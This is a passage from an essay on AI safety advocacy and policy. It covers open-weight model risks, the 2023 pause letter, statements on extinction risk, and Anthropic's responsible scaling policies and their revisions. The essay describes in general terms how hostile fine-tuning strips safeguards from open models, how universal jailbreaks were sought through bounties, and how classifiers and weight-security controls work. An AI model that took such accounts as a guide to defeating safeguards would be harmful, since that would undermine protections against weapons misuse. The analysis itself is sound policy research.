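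Wallace and colleagues gave much the same warning about a series of open releases. OpenAI did check gpt-oss against a fixed threshold as well as against competitors' models, which is a good answer to the warning if the threshold stays the same. But OpenAI hasn't published the threshold, so nobody outside the company can check whether it has changed.

### The case for and against open weights

Supporters of open weights include Mark Zuckerberg. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends his 2024 letter as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta released its models. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian argues that people should be able to own AI instead of renting it from a few companies. His examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and farmers in East Africa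 who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

Tse and colleagues also make the argument about power, but their case from safety research is the most relevant to safety advocates. With open weights, outsiders can check a developer's statements against the model itself and attack it with the same tools criminals would use. They don't need the company's permission, and the company can't cut off their access if they publish something embarrassing. This avoids much of the trouble METR had with its review, although outsiders can't tell from the weights alone what the developer trained the model on.

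The main argument against releasing model weights is that a mistake is permanent. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers could not undo the harm and should look for less risky ways to get the benefits of openness. Stephen Casper, a researcher who works on safeguards, says in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current defences fail after only dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the concern that the danger may become obvious only after a major attack, which could turn the public against openness altogether.

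It is less clear how many people could carry out such an attack. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining those models takes a lot of computing power and skill. That barrier probably won't last long. A small model such as gpt-oss-20b already runs on a laptop, and once one skilled group removes a model's safeguards and shares the result, anyone can download it.

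Both sides have a good case, and which is stronger depends on the model. If a model can't do severe harm, it hardly matters that its release is permanent, and the benefits are real. Releasing a model that could help a novice start an epidemic would be justified only if the independent research it allowed were extraordinarily valuable. Models between these extremes are harder to judge, and their developers need reliable tests or safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

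### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A model can't easily reveal information it never learned, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this could protect open-weight models. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, wrote the paper with Geoffrey Irving and others at the UK AI Security Institute.

They filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms connected with dangerous biology, and passed about 92% of documents straight away. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered data. (The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the first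 had flagged.)

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and were no worse at anything else the researchers tested. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering is also cheap enough that its cost doesn't justify ignoring it.

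However, a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. The researchers combined filtering with a second defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, and this helped. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the missing information.

OpenAI's experiment suggests that the gap is serious. The retrained gpt-oss improved at biology mostly because it stopped refusing and learned to use a web browser, and filtering prevents neither. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. This shows that a mild filter may achieve little, but it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered much more strictly.

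Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out facts about pathogens and still have a useful model, but leaving out programming, which is most of what a hacker needs, would ruin the product. Nobody has shown that filtering works as well on models hundreds of times larger, which may be able to infer the missing facts.

### How far open models trail in late 2026

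In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | United States | 71 |
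| **DeepSeek-R1** | China | 130 |
| **Kimi K3** | China | 95 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | China | 64 |
| **Amazon Ergo** | United States | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open model and matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Based on Epoch AI's data, Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, reports an average gap of about four months. The real gap is larger if laboratories have better models that they haven't released.

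The gap in days between open and closed models shows no clear trend, but open models have become much more capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If the delay stays constant, open models will reach each dangerous level of capability a few months after closed ones. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the closed model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. If the usual delay of two to six months applies to hacking, an open model could do the same by about March 2027.

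One company's restraint therefore achieves little on its own. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, people could have downloaded Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 instead. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, according to Transformer, and presented no comparable safety tests. Even the leader in open models has limited power to slow their spread. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December would still have been at least as good as Ergo, so the gap would have grown by at most 84 days. That delay could be valuable to people fixing security flaws.

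A common limit would achieve more, and it would have to include China. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes cheap open models as a threat to America's bet on the most advanced closed ones, which gives Chinese companies a commercial and political reason to keep publishing. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have discussed limiting overseas access to the country's best models.

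Safety advocates have made some progress with Chinese developers directly. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Z.AI agreed that open-weight developers should respond to signs of danger at lower levels of capability than closed developers, because they can't add safeguards after release. The framework appeared only in November, so it is too early to tell whether Z.AI will follow it.

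## The 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause

Until 2023, few safety advocates were willing to publicly demand a limit that would bind every laboratory at once. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said in 2022 that the question he got most from readers of his AI posts was why, if advocates thought AI companies might end the world, they didn't fight them the way environmentalists fight oil companies.

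### The case for staying friends

Alexander had already warned that shaming would hurt the most careful companies first. He described the choice as superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He admitted he had made up the dates, and that a delay of thirty years instead of four might change the answer.

Alexander also thought advocates had a lot to lose by fighting the companies, which paid for safety teams, gave them access to the latest models, and were listening to one group's proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most other AI researchers were neutral or mildly friendly, and safety research needed to recruit from them. If advocates fought the companies, these researchers might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander called the case for doing so "pretty slim", though he was more open to regulation, including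 rules that would benefit the biggest companies by shutting out their competitors.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, replied that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She pointed out that the same people who thought coordinating a slowdown was too ambitious had spent years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence. She was only tentatively in favour of slowing down, and mainly wanted people to stop dismissing the idea.

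She objected to describing a call for caution as a betrayal of friends in the laboratories. Many of those friends also thought AI might kill everyone, she argued, and asking them to slow down would not violate their rights, because they had no right to endanger the world. Advocates who feared retaliation should say so rather than talk of betrayal. If safety researchers did need to stay on good terms with the companies, plenty of other people could ask for the slowdown.

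Restraint also seemed more ordinary to her than the debate assumed. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, although countries never had to negotiate a detailed global bargain to bring that about. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. (That example also shows that caution can be very costly.)

### Is it really a race?

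Grace's most useful argument is a small game. Two players can each build a dangerous technology at a cost of one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player ten units instead. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
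| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should build if B builds, and hold back if B holds back. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma between the two AI companies, where going fast was best whatever the other did. Here neither player wants to build first, so a believable promise from each to hold back would be enough.

The result depends on the chance of disaster, *d*. With Grace's other numbers, building alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*d*, which beats holding back only if *d* is below 45%. If the other player is building, joining in is better unless *d* is above 90%. Human extinction is presumably much worse than losing to a rival, so suppose that disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of ten. The expected payoff of building alone is then 9 − 110*d*, which beats holding back only if *d* is below about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because once one player builds, the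 danger is the same whether or not the other joins in.

In this version of the game, someone who accepts the median researcher's estimate of 5% would still race, while someone who believes 20% would gladly stop if everyone else did. The numbers are invented, but the game shows why persuading laboratories one at a time might fail even if all of them are frightened, and why an advocate would do better to ask them all at once.

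### What the letter requested

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to pause. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and newspapers reported on it a week after that date. Fortune (2023) described the institute as one of the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn.

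The institute called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

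OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The letter quoted this and added, "That point is now." This was clever, since OpenAI could hardly object to the principle and had left only the timing open.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the day it was announced, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually reached 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, advised the institute's staff on the text and signed it. Someone shared the letter before the planned date, and pranksters added false names, which the institute had to remove.

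### Objections and replies

The institute answered its critics within days in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

**The letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was unclear.** The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. That generally works, but OpenAI had refused to say how much computation GPT-4 took, so its rivals would have had to guess the limit. The proxy also leaves out most of the improvement from methods applied after the main training, such as RLHF. The letter asked for verification but proposed no method, and six months was probably too short to develop one.

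One objection to the pause was that other countries or companies would catch up. The institute replied that six months wasn't long enough for that, and that nobody wins by building something uncontrollable. It seems to have been right about the timing, because no competitor released a model generally thought better than GPT-4 within six months. That argument would be less convincing today, when by Raschka's count the best open model is about three months behind the closed ones. The second argument, which Grace also makes, persuades only people who already think the danger is large.

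**Critics said it distracted from present harms.** The first paper the letter cites is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose listed authors, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, promptly objected. They wanted attention on the harm companies were already doing to workers, artists and the public, and thought talk of powerful digital minds helped companies sell their products. The institute answered that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported laws addressing both, including the EU's AI Act. Hoes and Gilardi later tested the distraction claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it and no less worried about present harms. This is fairly good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators, whose time is limited.

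When critics asked for a precedent, the institute pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA after halting some of the work. The comparison is less encouraging than the institute suggested, because the people calling for restraint at Asilomar were largely those doing the experiments, whereas most signatories of the pause letter had no training run to stop.

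### What the laboratories did next

Sam Altman said in April that an early draft of the letter had wrongly described OpenAI as training GPT-5, and that the company would not start for some time. OpenAI spent the next few months extending GPT-4 and selling it more widely, and in September it added image input and voice conversations to ChatGPT.

No government imposed a moratorium. At an event in May, Google announced its PaLM 2 model and said it was already training a successor, Gemini, which came out in December. TechCrunch reported in April that Anthropic was telling investors it wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

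Neither PaLM 2 nor Claude 2 was clearly stronger than GPT-4, so releasing them didn't go against the request. Gemini is the clearest case of a laboratory continuing anyway, since Google meant it to compete with GPT-4. OpenAI may have come close to complying, but there is little reason to think the letter was the cause. Nearly three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a six-month gap before the next big training run would have been normal. Altman was correcting an error, and gave no sign that OpenAI had changed its plans.

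The letter may have had more effect on politics. The institute reported that UNESCO had used it to urge governments to act faster on AI ethics. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming people at the same time, and nobody can separate their influence from the letter's.

### The sentence that laboratory heads signed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

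None of those three chief executives had signed the pause letter two months earlier. The obvious explanation is that the new statement didn't commit them to anything. It specified no action, deadline or responsible party, so an executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run.

| Statement | What it called for | Signatures | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
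| **Pause letter, March 2023** | Six months without training anything above GPT-4 | 31,810 | None |
| **Extinction risk, May 2023** | Making the risk a global priority | Over 350 at launch | All three |
| **Superintelligence, October 2025** | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 134,015 | None |
| **Anthropic, November 2026** | Rejecting the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Over 1,000 in a week | None named |

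The signature totals aren't comparable, because some of the lists were open to the public for years. The last column suggests that leaders agree most readily when a statement commits them to the least, though four statements are too few to establish a rule. Some leaders may also have thought the pause letter was badly designed, which would be a reason to refuse it regardless of how much it committed them to.

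The 2025 statement is a better test of the companies' motives than the pause letter. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wrote that it believed the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure from competitors. If competition was all that stopped them, they should have welcomed a ban that applied to everyone. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) records signatures from six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none from a senior leader at any of them. Perhaps these leaders doubted that a ban would hold in China, or thought it would never be lifted. But some of them probably just wanted to build superintelligence, a motive that competition alone doesn't explain.

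The one exception was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.AI, who signed. A company behind the leaders has less to lose from a ban, but his signature still counts against the view that no executive will ever endorse a demanding request. So do the calls for a slowdown that frontier chief executives made in September 2026, reported in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

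Grace had guessed that convincing about ten laboratory leaders that the danger was enormous would produce a decent slowdown. The extinction statement is some evidence against her guess, because three of the most important leaders said the danger was real and kept going. But even a weak statement can be useful, and this one put their belief on record, so critics could compare their behaviour with it.

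### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety took that approach with Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

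*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signatories by the following evening, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 by 24 November. Some, including the RLHF researcher Geoffrey Irving, had spent years working on the problem from inside. Others wanted AI to develop faster. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Tegmark's name appeared beside Guillaume Verdon's, the founder of a movement to accelerate technology. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything".

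That breadth made the statement newsworthy and probably also explains why it contains no request that Anthropic could grant. People who want a ban on superintelligence and people who want it sooner can agree that a company is hypocritical, but they could not have agreed on what it should do next. The pause letter, by contrast, made a clear request, but few of its signatories could carry it out.

Alexander's warning applies here more than it did to the pause letter, which addressed every laboratory. The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. A rival that never made that claim could avoid this criticism while continuing to neglect safety. But a false reputation for safety would do harm if it attracted idealistic staff or persuaded politicians that they needn't act. Whether to single out Anthropic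 therefore depends on whether it really is more careful than its rivals and whether its example improves them.

Anthropic maintains that it does. In response to wider criticism, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development could also succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding a ban on AI that builds better AI. The sale still raised over $81 billion, so the statement didn't stop Anthropic from getting the money it needed, though it may have lost the company some goodwill.

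Nate Soares, who signed the letter, made a more demanding version of the criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He wasn't sure whether expecting to be safer than your competitors could justify building a technology that threatens everyone. But he argued that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. By that standard, Anthropic would have to make a safer product and also work as hard as it could for a world in which nobody had to race.

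## Responsible scaling policies

Six months after the pause letter, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy (RSP). It would keep building more capable models, but promised to pause if they became too dangerous for its safeguards. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thought RSPs were a better thing to ask for than the letter's pause. He complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that people calling for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas RSPs were concrete.

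### How the policies work

The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea with Paul Christiano and others. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains how such a policy works. A company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It decides which test results would show that a model has or may have the capability, and which safeguards such a model would need. It then tests its models regularly. If a model gets one of those results before the safeguards are ready, the company stops making its models more capable until the safeguards are in place.

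In the biological example, the company needs one safeguard to stop users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a weapon, and another to stop criminals from stealing the weights. Without the first, the company can't use the model, even internally. Without the second, it must protect the weights as well as it can and stop developing models with that capability.

METR hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found danger. It acknowledged that it might not be possible to make the tests reliable enough.

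Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice". It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

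A model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next, so Anthropic added a sixfold margin. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), using tests sensitive enough to flag a model at a sixth of the compute that would make it dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should flag it at 100. A model that narrowly passed at 99 units would face its next test at 396, still well below 600. This works only if the company has a fairly good idea of how much compute would make a model dangerous.

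### How the idea spread

OpenAI published a draft of its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework rated dangers as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI said it would release a model only if its rating was medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels" for several dangers.

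Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in February 2025. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI). Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026).

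Anthropic's example probably helped, but the British government was also promoting the idea in 2023, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* noted with approval. OpenAI and Google might therefore have written similar policies anyway, though perhaps later and in less detail.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. By then, a model met the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's own tests concentrated on biology.

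In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, and another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports average scores of 25% without the model and 63% with it, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that one of 5 or more would add significant risk.

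Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side, but the trial was too small to settle the question. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way. If both were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). The upper threshold also made little sense for this trial. A group that scores 25% unaided can at most quadruple its score, so no model could have reached 5. (Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant the difference between the two scores.)

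The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **First long virology task** | Under 50% reassuring, over 80% alarming | 83% |
| **Second long virology task** | Under 50% reassuring, over 80% alarming | 72% |
| **Virology questions with images** | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| **Questions about biological weapons** | Matching experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
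| **Designing DNA that evades screening** | A working design for at least one pathogen | None |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic concluded that it could not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold or rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

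The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the main target was universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's defences. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for these. One of them found a universal jailbreak early on and received $25,000, and Anthropic then fixed the flaw.

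*Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, such as requiring two people to approve access. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems, which helps because the weights are so large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte file, and the company might notice in that time.

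There is no sign that any of this delayed the release. After launching its previous model in February, Anthropic had decided to prepare the safeguards for its next top model whether or not they proved necessary, and it met the deadline set by its policy. "We really don't want to impact customers," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025).

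Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic in 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something very much like its policy. Many teams had to cooperate: some had to run the classifiers cheaply, some had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and some had to get cloud companies to apply the same rules. He thinks that without a company-wide requirement, only some teams would have made this a priority. He is less sure that it was worth so much effort, and worries that the focus on stolen weights drew attention away from ordinary security. His account is valuable because he saw the work from inside, but he was also responsible for the policy and is married to Anthropic's president.

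### Companies that write their own rules

Anthropic loosened several of its requirements before they could constrain it much. In October 2024 it decided that early signs that a model could copy itself would lead only to more testing and preparation, not automatically to ASL-3. This change may have been justified, since Anthropic had set the original threshold before it understood the danger well. But it also dropped a promise to define ASL-4, including tests for warning signs, before training any ASL-3 model.

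Journalist Garrison Lovely's article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) drew attention to the missing definition. Anthropic told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one contained thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that these were high-level descriptions without the promised tests. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up document linked from its list of versions.

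The timing of another change was worse. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic revised the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky says protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. He is probably right, but a requirement does little good if the company removes the hard part a week before it applies.

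In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are useful, but the clause still lets the least careful company lower the standard for a more careful one. Judging open models by their marginal risk has the same problem.

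Critics complained that outsiders couldn't check Google's safety testing in time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and the report it published weeks later had little detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google said it was keeping them. Even if a late report describes good tests, outsiders can't criticise them until the public is already using the model.

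A senior safety researcher at a leading company told Lovely in February 2024 that voluntary arrangements would work only until companies got close to human-level AI, when competition would take over.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safeguards fell behind. It called this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates its own plans from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of those measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

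| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards aren't ready** | Pause training or delay release | Delay highly capable models only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| **If rivals' models are dangerous too** | That doesn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be | That can help justify going ahead, if the board and an oversight trust approve |
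| **Safeguards for later models** | Define each level before training models at the level below | Recommend them to the industry, and set public goals that aren't binding |

Under Anthropic's new policy, a model is highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The promise to delay when clearly ahead is roughly how Bostrom hoped a leading developer would use its lead. The promise to match careful competitors resembles going slow in the two-company example when *q*, the chance that the rival will also go slow, is high. But Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about every close competitor, which companies that keep their work secret will find hard to provide.

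Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results. (In another sign that the risk was hard to assess, Hong and colleagues reported that month that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices could complete a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory.) Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had judged that nobody could yet reliably protect model weights from the most capable states.

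Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds that the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had reached one could have meant pausing for years, which gave everyone involved a reason to find that it hadn't. He also writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's 2023 explanation partly supports him, because METR suggested letting a company continue if others raced ahead, provided the company admitted its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state, but from October 2024 a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

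Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was probably not the main cause of the change. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the two, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

Critics objected most to how Anthropic had described the old promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it accountable. Another said people had chosen careers on that basis. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why any other company should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy, though a reader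 of Mowshowitz's post asked where he had called it empty beforehand.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcomed a new requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still assesses most of its own work, because it must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Chris Painter, who runs METR, also liked the reports but feared the same "frog-boiling" effect that worries critics of repeated open releases.

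The argument about incentives is the best reason for the change, because a threshold is useless if nobody will admit that a model has crossed it. But the argument doesn't explain why Anthropic removed so much at once. As Williams and Freund suggest, the company could have promised minimum spending on safety, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. And if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for binding rules much harder than it was.

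### The thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic now has two biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

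That judgement matters less than it would have under the old policy. If Mythos had crossed the higher threshold, the February policy would have required Anthropic to extend its existing type of protection to more uses and to advise governments about the most worrying threats. The policy only recommends that the industry protect against well-resourced attackers, including some states. Anthropic therefore has less reason to deny that a model is dangerous, but it also has to do less if it admits the danger. Anthropic revised the policy three more times between April and May.

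### Better safeguards, or permission to continue?

The ASL-3 safeguards are among the best evidence that advocates have changed what a laboratory does. METR and Christiano had worked out the idea before Anthropic acted, Anthropic's policy closely matched it, and carrying it out used computing power and staff time and frustrated some customers. The comparison with other companies is less clear, because some later added similar classifiers and may have been either copying Anthropic or responding to the same danger. Some of the original promises no longer hold, but California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

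Any effect on the pace of development is much harder to find. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that no developer had yet had to stop for safety measures while others went ahead. The policy was clearly triggered only once, for Opus 4, and this led to better safeguards on schedule. That fits the explanation from incentives, since Anthropic did the difficult work while it could still release its models and withdrew the promise to pause when keeping it began to look like a disadvantage.

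Some advocates think the policies did harm by making continued scaling look responsible. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that around 2023 the safety community had to choose between asking governments to slow AI down and building tests that might justify a slowdown later. He guessed that about 60% of the community's talent and funding went to the second plan. Others disputed that estimate, noting that many people continued with technical research. METR had seen the danger of appearing to offer a substitute for regulation, and in October 2023, after readers complained, it rewrote part of its explanation to say that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a lasting, enforced global pause could reduce the risk significantly further, but seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

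Karnofsky replies that governments were even less willing to impose an immediate pause than to adopt rules triggered by tests. The response to the 2023 letter supports him, so the same people and money probably would not have won a slowdown at the time. But the promise could have been harmful even if a pause was unachievable. If it persuaded people to join or trust Anthropic because they thought the company would stop when its safeguards fell behind, then it helped Anthropic grow through a commitment that the company later withdrew.

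## The 2025 request to keep models' reasoning readable

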